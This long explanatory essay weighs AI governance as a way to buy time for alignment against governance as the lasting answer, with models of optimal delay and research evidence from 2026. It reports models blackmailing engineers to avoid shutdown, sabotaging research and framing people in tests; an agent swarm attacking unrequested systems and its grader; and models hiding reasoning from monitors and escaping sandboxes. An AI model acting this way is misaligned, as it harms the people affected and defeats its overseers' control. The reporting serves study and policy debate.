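# AI governance: a way to buy time for alignment, or the lasting solution?

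## What the two views say and where they came from

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements, institutions and company rules that determine how people build and use artificial intelligence. Nearly everyone who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic wants some governance, but they disagree about its purpose. Some regard it as a way to slow AI development until researchers learn to make powerful systems safe, after which the restrictions could mostly be lifted. Others think institutions will keep people safe in the long run, whether or not the researchers succeed. The answer affects when a ban should end, who should oversee AI companies, and where research money should go.

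### The basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The word also covers research aimed at this. The definition doesn't require those intentions to be good, so an aligned system could still do terrible things if its developers or users wanted it to.

The usual boundary between technical work and governance comes from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford. In his research agenda, *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) assigned the technical questions of how to build AI to safety research, and the institutions and settings in which people build and use it to governance. In a handbook chapter also titled *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) used "governance" to include policy work and research as well as norms and institutions. The word can therefore mean either a field of study or what that field studies, and the disagreement is about the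 latter.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Those tasks include designing AI, so a superintelligent system, or one slightly less capable, might improve its own successors very quickly. Dewey's (2014) Oxford slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, traced how this could lead to an accident. Someone unintentionally misuses a system with enormous powers of inference and planning. Having more resources, gaining ability and staying switched on help with any task, so a capable planner will tend to seek all three. At sufficient scale the side effects are global, as the system spreads its infrastructure and neutralises whatever threatens its plan. The result is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them.

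Compute is the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It interests would-be regulators because chips are physical goods that must be manufactured, shipped and supplied with electricity. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, reviewed the scarce resources that an authority might restrict, from programmers to internet access, and judged chip factories the rarest, with about 200 in the world at the time. They also noted that closing the factories would not affect the chips people already own, which might be enough.

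### Two claims about what governance is for

The time-buying view is that governance mainly serves to delay dangerous AI until researchers have solved alignment. This is true only if the main danger comes from systems that do not do what anyone intended. Research must also be able to remove that danger, and must get further in ten years than in two. Once a method exists, developers everywhere must either adopt it or be unable to do much harm without it. People who hold the view often add that society should rely on institutions no longer than necessary, because treaties and agencies let some violations through and weaken over time, while an aligned superintelligence could protect people more dependably than any human institution.

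The institutional view is that lasting safety comes from institutions, distributed power and verification, which means checking that other parties are keeping an agreement. For this to be true, much of the danger must come from outside the machine, from competition, war or the ambitions of whoever controls it, and human arrangements must be able to contain these threats for as long as the technology exists. The view is false if a single aligned superintelligence would make everybody safe no matter who built it, or if no institution can last long enough. Both views could be false, since alignment might prove too hard and treaties too weak.

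A thought experiment shows how the two views differ. Suppose someone published a method tomorrow that aligns any system, reliably and at no extra cost. Someone who holds the time-buying view without qualification would start lifting restrictions. Someone who holds the institutional view would point out that any army, company or dictator could now have an obedient superintelligence, and would want the restrictions at least as much as before.

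Actual proposals rarely fit either view neatly, and three questions help to place them. The first is what the danger is. Proposers who fear misaligned AI will look to laboratories for the solution, but those who fear whoever owns the AI will not. The second is what would end the delay (the exit condition). On the time-buying view it is a technical fact, such as a dependable way to align systems more capable than their makers, though an institution still has to judge whether the condition has been met. On the institutional view it is more likely to be a working inspectorate, or there is no exit condition because the rules were never meant as a delay. The third is what lasting arrangement the proposer wants (the end state). The candidates include a permanent ban, a single dominant system under some authority's control, and many systems in which defence stays ahead of attack. Someone who is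 buying time can put off this choice, on the ground that people with more time, or with an aligned superintelligence to advise them, will choose better. Someone who relies on institutions has to choose now, because the end state is what they are proposing.

The same measure can serve either view. For example, a cap on the compute used to train a model would have much the same wording under both, except for the clause that says when it expires.

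Many people reasonably hold a mixture of the two views, because the best course depends on facts that nobody yet knows. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compared three courses: cooperative development, a race for strategic advantage, and a global moratorium (a ban on developing AI beyond a set limit). The course that looked best depended on how difficult alignment is and how much time remains. Cooperation did well where alignment is fairly easy and the technology is far off, while seeking an advantage became more attractive where time is short and other countries seem unlikely to cooperate. People with the same values can therefore disagree because their forecasts differ, and someone can change sides after revising a forecast.

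Dafoe (2020) pointed out in *AI Governance*, an essay on how work in the field has an effect, that technical and political progress are sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements. They can substitute for each other because safety research is under less strain when developers race less, and racing is less deadly when safety research is better. They are complements when, for example, engineers make a new agreement possible by devising a way to verify what a rival is doing.

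### From a book chapter to a public demand

The disagreement predates the AI systems it is about. When Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a self-taught AI theorist, was drafting a chapter for a volume on global catastrophes, he could find no major work on the risks of AI to cite. He argued that the danger was misplaced confidence, because not knowing how to build a friendly AI need not kill anyone as long as the builders realize they don't know how.

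Yudkowsky's finished chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if one person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large body, such as a legislature or the United Nations, to act together. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place to finish a particular task. In this scheme, speeding up a desirable technology needs only a local strategy, slowing a dangerous one needs a majoritarian strategy and is hard, and halting one altogether tends to need a unanimous strategy and so is impossible. Yudkowsky thought it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to push through a global political change, though he did not think raising the money was easy.

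He also expected sharp jumps in machine intelligence. If the first AI to cross some threshold determines the outcome for everyone, then somebody has to get that AI right, and laws under which most AIs turn out friendly will arrive too late. Majoritarian measures, such as requiring researchers to report how they meant to keep their systems friendly, could suffice only if no lone defector can cause a global catastrophe. He thought the technology determines whether that condition holds, and that nobody can choose it. He applied the same argument to deliberately limited AIs. Unless they can stop unlimited ones, they don't change the outcome, because sooner or later somebody builds the kind of AI that everyone feared.

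Part of this argument is open to doubt. The damage one defector could do may be a fact of nature, but the number of people able to defect depends on who can get the chips, which governments can influence. Yudkowsky's own position also changed considerably. In 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the kind of measure his chapter had treated as impossible.

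Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made an early proposal to use an AI to deliberately delay the Singularity, the point at which self-improving machines make events impossible for people to predict. The delay would give people time to work out what kind of Singularity they wanted. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) imagined a system somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a large force of robots. Its makers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. It would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, and within 200 years it would hand over control to something more intelligent.

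Goertzel's case for the Nanny rested on five premises: nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology; the means of mass destruction keep getting cheaper and easier to use; human monitoring will fall further behind; a Nanny is much easier to build than a system that would reliably bring about a good Singularity; and a permanent or very long restraint on technology is undesirable. He marked only the last as a value judgment. The argument depends most on the claim that a Nanny is easier to build, which critics disputed. According to the LessWrong forum's reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon held that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of friendly AI. Goertzel had already answered a similar objection by saying that the worst difficulty is keeping goals stable through radical self-modification, which the Nanny would not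 undergo. This answers only part of the objection, because the builders must still state the Nanny's goals correctly, which he conceded was "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He offered no remedy for the case where somebody notices a fatal flaw just after switching the Nanny on.

The strangest part of the scheme is that it ends on a fixed date, whether or not researchers have solved the problem. If they solved it in 20 years, everyone would still wait out the other 180, and if they had not solved it in 200, one obvious option was to launch the Nanny again. The academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allowed for a design that would delay the Singularity until humanity understood it better and another that would prevent it permanently, so the same machine could buy time or govern for ever, depending on its settings.

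Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, considered what a delay has to end in if there could be a sudden leap to superintelligence. If every AI project carries some risk of catastrophe, the chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. In the simplest case, where each project has the same independent risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one per cent, for example, the chance is about 61 per cent after 50 projects, 37 per cent after 100 and 10 per cent after 230. A slowdown means fewer projects a year, so the chance of survival falls more slowly, but it still approaches zero unless somebody drives the risk per project towards zero fast enough or stops the risky projects.

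Research could lower the risk, but the risk has to fall in every project, not just the careful ones, and Dewey expected many projects to be unable or unwilling to implement a robust solution. He thought four kinds of strategy could end the danger: international coordination; a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own across the globe; a project that AI has made powerful; or some other decisive technological advantage. Only international coordination is governance in the ordinary sense, while the others depend on some person, group or AI gaining an advantage over everyone else.

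Turchin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the technical side. They called a solution local if it makes one AI safe and global if it makes every AI safe (Yudkowsky had used "local" for a task that a few people can carry out). Aligning one system does not prevent a dangerous one from appearing elsewhere. A local solution therefore needs a way to become global, and they named an international agreement or the first such AI gaining sole global power. They also mentioned gentler aids, such as selling safety tools to other developers. This is awkward for anyone who expects alignment to make governance unnecessary, since someone must still ensure that the developers who lag behind use the method.

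Dafoe widened the subject in a 2018 agenda that listed four sources of catastrophe, only one of which was superhuman AI at odds with human values. The others were totalitarian rule made robust by surveillance and automated weapons, war between great powers, and a slow erosion of values as competition forces everybody to give up what they care about to keep up. Dafoe also listed time as one of eight things people need if they are to build and use advanced AI for everyone's benefit, along with goals, incentives, worldview, training, resources, support and a suitable organisation. The right institutions, Dafoe wrote, were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks, and without them it might take a technical miracle. This is nearly the pure institutional view, qualified only by "plausibly".

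In his 2020 essay, Dafoe gave reasons for this breadth. Writers on AI risk had mostly thought about accidents and misuse, where some identifiable person could have acted better just before the harm. Dafoe added structural risks, using the example of the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change without any one person being to blame. Focusing on the few groups likely to build a superintelligence makes sense for someone who expects a single one to emerge soon from rapid self-improvement, but anyone who expects many systems to spread through economies and armies, as electricity did, also has to worry about existing institutions. Even the developer of a single superintelligence would, in Dafoe's view, have to work out how to institutionalise control over it and share out what it produces. He called this problem constitution design, and an alignment method would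 not settle it.

Until 2023, this was a conversation among specialists. In 2019 Turchin and colleagues remarked that not many people argued for a global ban, and it was 2022 before some in the alignment field argued for buying time as work in its own right. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Thousands of people signed, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading developer stopped.

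In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, but wrote that the demand had "made little sense" in 2023 because the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of significant deception, so slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought that the models of 2026 gave researchers plenty to study, and that an extra year or two, properly used, could greatly reduce the risk.

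This may well be right about alignment research, but it is less fair to the letter, whose signatories did say what the six months were for. They wanted shared safety protocols with outside auditors, and faster development of regulators, liability rules and oversight of large pools of compute. None of that had to wait for models capable of deception. A pause in 2023 would have done little for alignment experiments, so it made more sense to people who thought the institutions were late.

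## How extra time is meant to become safer AI

A delay only postpones the danger from AI unless researchers and developers use it to make systems safer. The time-buying view therefore requires several steps to succeed in order. Somebody must first slow down the developers who might build a dangerous system, or at least the fastest of them. Researchers must then spend the extra months on work that would otherwise have come too late. What they learn must still hold for systems more capable than the ones they studied, and developers must adopt it.

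### The 2022 argument for buying time

In a November 2022 forum post, *Instead of Technical Research, More People Should Focus on Buying Time*, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued for treating buying time as a job in its own right. A few months earlier, they had been encouraging nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. They now thought 40 to 60 per cent of alignment researchers should work on buying time instead, and estimated that only about 20 per cent were doing so.

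They assumed that AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, would probably arrive within 5 to 15 years. They also assumed that existing approaches to alignment would probably fail, and that alignment work was far behind where it needed to be. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy, or AGI to take fifty years, has much less reason to follow the advice.

They admitted to knowing little about government, and most of their proposals were not for legislation. They wanted researchers to explain the risks to staff at AI companies, write papers that turned abstract worries into experiments, and devise tests for dangerous behaviour. They reasoned that company leaders who feared a catastrophe and had something practical to do about it would train fewer large models, trust each other enough not to race, and publish fewer of their methods. Publishing methods speeds up everybody's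 work. Google's language model PaLM, for example, trained about 15 per cent faster thanks to a technique that was already public.

The post's central claim, by Larsen and colleagues, was that people differ much more in their ability to do good alignment research than in their ability to buy time. They guessed that the best researchers might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, whereas many ordinary graduates of a training programme could write a clear paper about known risks or organise a useful meeting. A median researcher who gains an extra month gains it for the best researchers too. They acknowledged that the claim depends on the project, since designing a good test may take rarer skills than running a routine alignment experiment. The claim is also hard to act on, because they wanted the most promising people to stay in research but thought it extremely hard to tell which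 of the top tenth of junior researchers would become exceptional.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a researcher has *n* years left to work before dangerous AI arrives, and that the field has *p* equally productive researchers. By staying in research, this person contributes *n* researcher-years. By delaying the arrival by *m* years, the same person gives everyone *m* more years and so contributes *m* × *p*. Buying time is the better choice if

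*m* × *p* > *n*.

A common guess in late 2022 was that about 300 people worked on alignment. With that many people, a two-week delay would add 300 × 2/52, or about 11.5, researcher-years of work, while one researcher with ten years left would add ten. A delay of about twelve days would equal that researcher's contribution.

If researchers differ widely in talent, this argument is stronger for most of them but much weaker for the best few. Suppose ten of the 300 are each worth fifty median researchers. The field then does the work of 790 median researchers, and a median researcher would need to cause a delay of less than five days to match ten years of their own research. One of the best ten would need to cause a delay of about eight months.

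The inequality leaves out how hard it is to get the two weeks. One reader pointed out that some 30,000 people were advancing AI capabilities, a hundred for each alignment researcher, and concluded that a person would have to be about a hundred times better at buying time than at research. The figure is right if progress is proportional to the number of people working on it and the only way to slow it is to persuade them to stop, one at a time. Removing one person in 30,000 for ten years delays AI by about three hours. Across 300 alignment researchers, that delay is worth a tenth of a researcher-year, so a hundred people would have to be persuaded to stop to match one researcher's ten years of work. A test that several companies agree to act on, or a rule that binds them all, slows thousands of people at once, so the hundred-to-one ratio matters much less. The objection therefore weakens the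 case for individual persuasion more than the case for governance.

A larger worry is that the multiplier also applies to mistakes. An effort that accidentally brings dangerous AI forward by two weeks loses the field the same 11.5 researcher-years. In a reply to the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, said that telling people how powerful AI will be mostly makes them want to help build it. He thought buying time might be among the best things he could do himself, but expected most people who followed the advice to make matters worse.

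Some history supports his view. Landau-Taylor (2025), in the *Palladium* essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, traced several leading AI companies back to people who were warning about AI. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and Yudkowsky's arguments inspired the team that founded OpenAI. This doesn't prove that the warnings sped up AI overall, because others might have started similar companies anyway, but it does mean that nobody should assume *m* is positive.

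Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that an hour spent on buying time would yield between 1.5 and 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. Unless they had already allowed for efforts that backfire, a small share of these could erase the gain at the low end. If one effort in six did as much harm as each of the other five did good, the average yield would fall from 1.5 hours to one, the same as spending the hour on research directly.

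### Early time and late time

The value of a delay may depend greatly on when it happens. Larsen and colleagues put most weight on "end time", the period just before somebody would otherwise deploy a dangerous system. In their example, a company finds misaligned behaviour while testing a nearly finished model, then stops and warns its competitors. Researchers can then study a system very similar to the dangerous one. They know which design they have to align, and they can use capable AI assistants, which Larsen and colleagues guessed might make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable. If companies had instead slowed down years earlier by publishing less, researchers would have gained a year without either advantage.

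The growth of a young field is a reason to want a delay, but not a reason to want it early. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, an essay on how much people can achieve before advanced AI arrives, notes that money, researchers and knowledge all compound over time. If the 300 researchers of 2022 increased by 20 per cent a year, there would be about 1,850 after ten years, and an eleventh year would add at least 1,850 researcher-years. A one-year delay at any point would add that eleventh year, even if the slowdown came in the second year. The timing mainly affects how capable the available AI systems are while researchers use the added time.

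A cautious company that slows down early also uses up its lead over less careful rivals, and may have none left at the end. Larsen and colleagues thought the leading companies were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. They accepted some extra risk that the wrong developer would come first in return for a better chance of finding a solution. Larsen regarded this trade-off as the strongest argument against their proposal.

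People can avoid much of this downside by preparing agreements and tests early but using them late. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, makes a similar case in an essay on capability restraint, his term for deliberately slowing or stopping progress in what AI can do. He thinks the argument is especially strong for "building the brakes", so that people can stop if they get better evidence that they need to.

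People who wait for the end may not notice it in time. By September 2026, Amodei thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If this continues, the most valuable period may last only weeks unless someone has already arranged to extend it.

### Competing uses for the time

People who agree that a delay would help often disagree about how to use it. Amodei wants to use it to study and correct current models, which he considers far more informative than those of 2023. His main example is an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with employee-level access, so that they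 can assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished product.

A reader of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a more general version of this argument. If AI is dangerous, it will probably do limited damage many times before it can do unlimited damage, and slower development gives people longer to learn from each failure. This requires enough time between the small failures and the large ones. In September 2026, after the OpenAI incident, Amodei wrote that he feared a swarm no better aligned than the one in that incident could take over computers across the entire internet within another 6 to 12 months. Without a slowdown, then, there may be little time to learn from the small failures.

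Carlsmith wants the time chiefly so that AI systems can do alignment research, because human researchers are too few and too slow. He therefore doubts that a ban on all AI research is wise. He would rather have rules that let developers move to each new level of capability only after showing that they can do so safely. A misaligned AI assistant might produce research with flaws that its supervisors miss, so part of the delay has to go into making the assistants trustworthy and checking their work. The assistants can also speed up capabilities research. Larsen and colleagues counted on them only if they would help alignment more than capabilities, or if people could still buy time once the assistants existed.

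People who have little hope for current methods may want to use the time to make humans more intelligent and leave the problem to the enhanced people. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one participant doubted that even a hundred years of work would solve the open technical problems, and so had come to think human enhancement much more important. Another replied that enhanced people would probably advance capabilities faster than alignment unless the enhancement went mainly to alignment researchers. A third thought that relying on enhancement meant accepting a low chance of survival, because getting enough time was so unlikely. Carlsmith adds that the enhanced researchers may eventually have to experiment on real AI systems, which brings back the problem of doing so safely. He also expects that a halt would be hard to sustain for several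 decades. If enhancement worked only on embryos, the first people enhanced would need about twenty years to grow up, so this plan depends far more on a long delay than Amodei's does.

The remaining use of extra time is to improve institutions, but Landau-Taylor objected to the whole idea of delay. He argued that nobody had explained why a slower pace would lead to wiser decisions, except Yudkowsky, who planned to wait for enhanced humans. In his view, American institutions had been getting worse, so delaying AGI by five or ten years would leave a less competent government to deal with it. He added that since nobody knew when AGI would arrive, a delay could as easily push it into a bad period as a good one. He recommended improving institutions directly, with officials who understand what they regulate, universities free of fraud, and technology companies led by engineers. He therefore agreed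 with the institutional view that competent institutions matter most, but rejected the slowdown that many of its supporters want.

The most common reply to Landau-Taylor in the LessWrong discussion was that he had mistaken the purpose of the extra time. Most advocates want it for technical work, which accumulates, whereas institutions can decline as well as improve. This reply is good if only an alignment method is needed, but weaker if developers also have to adopt the method, because getting reluctant companies and foreign governments to do so takes the competence that Landau-Taylor thought was disappearing.

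How much Landau-Taylor's argument matters depends on the length of the delay. A decline that takes decades to show will hardly be noticeable over one or two years, while researchers may learn a great deal in that time. Over thirty years, he could well be right. Institutions also don't all decline together. The British government founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and by 2026 the institute was testing leading models before their release, whatever was happening to government in general. Landau-Taylor was also indifferent to timing partly because he believed, in January 2025, that there was no reason to expect superintelligence soon. That belief is much harder to defend now that AI systems help to build their successors.

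### Evidence from 2026

Recent research gives some idea of what a year can achieve. In a 2025 study, Anthropic placed AI models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's own models had done this. They concluded that the cause was largely a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of conversations, while the test required the model to use software tools.

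Researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the model misbehaved. They averaged the rate over three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training text is counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
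| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last result is the most interesting because in those examples a human user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The training still changed how the model behaved when it had to act, and it used about a twenty-eighth of the text. The researchers produced the examples by having Claude rewrite each answer to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs that behave well. Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were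 not about blackmail. In other experiments, improvements from this sort of training survived a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its behaviour.

These results support Amodei's claim that the models of 2026 are worth studying. Researchers could not find the gap until they had models that could act, and within about a year they had a method that worked far beyond its training examples. The results also show a mistake that a company in a hurry might make. Training on cases that closely resembled the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in separate audits, so it mostly made the problem harder to detect. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They did not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its training scores, and they wrote that aligning superintelligent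 AI remains unsolved.

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey reported that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had found some exceptions, but nobody yet knows how far they extend.

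While training methods improved, it became harder to see what the models were doing. Oversight matters because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In May 2026 AISI judged that existing ways of overseeing AI largely worked well, but identified more than twenty ways they could deteriorate. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

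The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported some of the institute's measurements in *AI Learns "Mental Arithmetic" and Can Evade Monitoring?*. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, which is less useful if the model can solve problems without writing. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do this consistently over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

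Its researchers also instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, with safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

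Slowing capabilities while research continues should help with both problems, because alignment methods improve as researchers work on them, while the loss of oversight seems to come mostly from more capable models. The measurements also weaken the argument for saving a delay until the last moment. Time near the end is so valuable partly because researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones and use AI assistants. If they can no longer tell what those systems are doing, or whether to trust the assistants' research, they may get more from a delay that starts while the models are still fairly easy to monitor.

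Researchers also choose projects according to when they think the results will be needed. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. Lindsey reports that it now focuses more on research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because monitoring is getting harder and misbehaving models need investigation. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar move at Google DeepMind, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to more immediate problems. These choices are reasonable when dangerous systems may be close. But researchers would probably keep making them during a delay that came as a surprise or might end in any given month, and the slower work that pessimists consider essential would still not get done. To start that work, researchers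 would need to know in advance that they had several years.

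## How long a delay is worth

Researchers might want a delay of several years, but in that time people will die whom a safe superintelligence might have saved, and a pandemic or nuclear war could destroy civilization before anyone sees the benefit. Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes that safe superintelligence might remove. A delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the danger from AI by more than the background risk people face in the meantime. Several writers have modeled this comparison mathematically, and their answers range from no delay to several centuries.

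### When to stop waiting

Binder (2021) proposed one of the simplest models. Humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, *h*, and can build a superintelligence whenever it likes. With probability *p* the system is misaligned and everyone dies. Otherwise humanity is safe for good. Binder considers only the chance of reaching that safe state, which for a launch after *t* years is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*).

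The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and it shrinks every year. The second is the chance that the launch goes well, and it grows as research lowers *p*. Suppose research removes a share *s* of the remaining launch risk each year. In one year the chance of success rises by *s* × *p*, which is a proportional gain of *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*). Waiting pays while this gain exceeds the background risk:

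*s* × *p*/(1 − *p*) > *h*.

The gain from delay shrinks as the launch risk, *p*, falls, and it equals the cost when *p* reaches *h*/(*h* + *s*). Delay is therefore worth continuing until the risk falls to that level, and the date depends on how quickly researchers reduce it.

Suppose that launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk. The table shows how long to wait at three levels of background risk, assuming that a successful launch removes the background risk entirely and that only reaching the later era matters.

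| Background risk per year | Research removes 10% of launch risk a year | Research removes 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | launch now | launch now |
| 0.75% | about 10 years | launch now |
| 0.1% | about 30 years | about 70 years |

In the top row, with the faster research, the gain from waiting is 0.10 × 0.20/0.80, or 2.5 per cent, which only equals the background risk. At a background risk of 0.75 per cent, people would wait until the launch risk had fallen to about 7 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, they would wait until it had fallen to about 1 per cent.

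As research stalls and *s* approaches zero, the acceptable launch risk approaches 100 per cent. Under this rule, people should eventually launch even a system that will almost certainly kill them, because a constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity anyway and any chance of escape is better than none. An indefinite ban can therefore never be the best choice in this model. This assumes that background risk stays above some minimum for ever, but a civilization with centuries to spare might find other ways to reduce it.

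Binder also argued that publishing safety research could increase the total risk. Anyone who cares mainly about their own survival faces a higher background risk than humanity does, and will accept a more dangerous launch. If research removes 10 per cent of the launch risk each year, a government that sees a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch when the risk fell to about 9 per cent. A new technique that cut the risk from 12 to 8 per cent would lead it to launch immediately, when humanity as a whole would do better to wait. But without the technique, the government would have launched at 9 per cent in less than three years anyway, so publishing it does harm only if somebody could have used that time to stop the launch or build something safer.

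### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers how long a delay would be best for people who are already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people already die every day. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use.

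He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

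which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom denied that a 97 per cent risk was "acceptable". He meant only that launching at any lower risk would raise life expectancy under these assumptions.

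Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom next lets the launch risk fall over time. The delay that gives people the longest expected life is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the launch risk today and *r* is the continuous rate at which research lowers it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, or about 0.07 per cent. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. This is Binder's rule with a small allowance for the years that people live before the launch.

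Some of the results are below, with today's launch risk across the top.

| Launch risk removed each year | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | now | now | now | now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

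(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who reran the model found the misprint, and the formula confirms the correction.)

An early launch makes more sense when research is either very slow or very fast. If research is very slow, people die of other causes during the wait while the launch becomes hardly any safer. If it is very fast, the risk soon falls so low that waiting longer would achieve little. The longest delays come in between, as the last column shows. A launch after a short delay can still be very dangerous. Someone who faces a 50 per cent risk at the start, and whose research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, would wait nine years and then launch with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

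Bostrom then changes what people value. He lets them care less about the distant future, makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and accounts for most people's refusal to take an even bet between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He concludes that these changes leave the general pattern intact, which is true if research is fast. With a 50 per cent launch risk that research halves each year, the best delay stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years throughout. If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk a year, reasonable-looking assumptions can give very different answers. In the simplest version, it is best to launch now. Discounting the future by 3 per cent a year makes the best delay 29 years, also doubling the quality of life after launch brings it back to zero, and adding caution about gambles raises it to 4.4 years.

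The pace of research will probably vary too. Like Larsen and colleagues, Bostrom expects it to be fastest near the end, once researchers have the real system to work with. In his more detailed model, the launch risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. If AGI is five years away and research removes 10 per cent of the risk a year until then, the best pause after it arrives is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 20 per cent, 1.3 years for 50 per cent and 4.5 years for 95 per cent.

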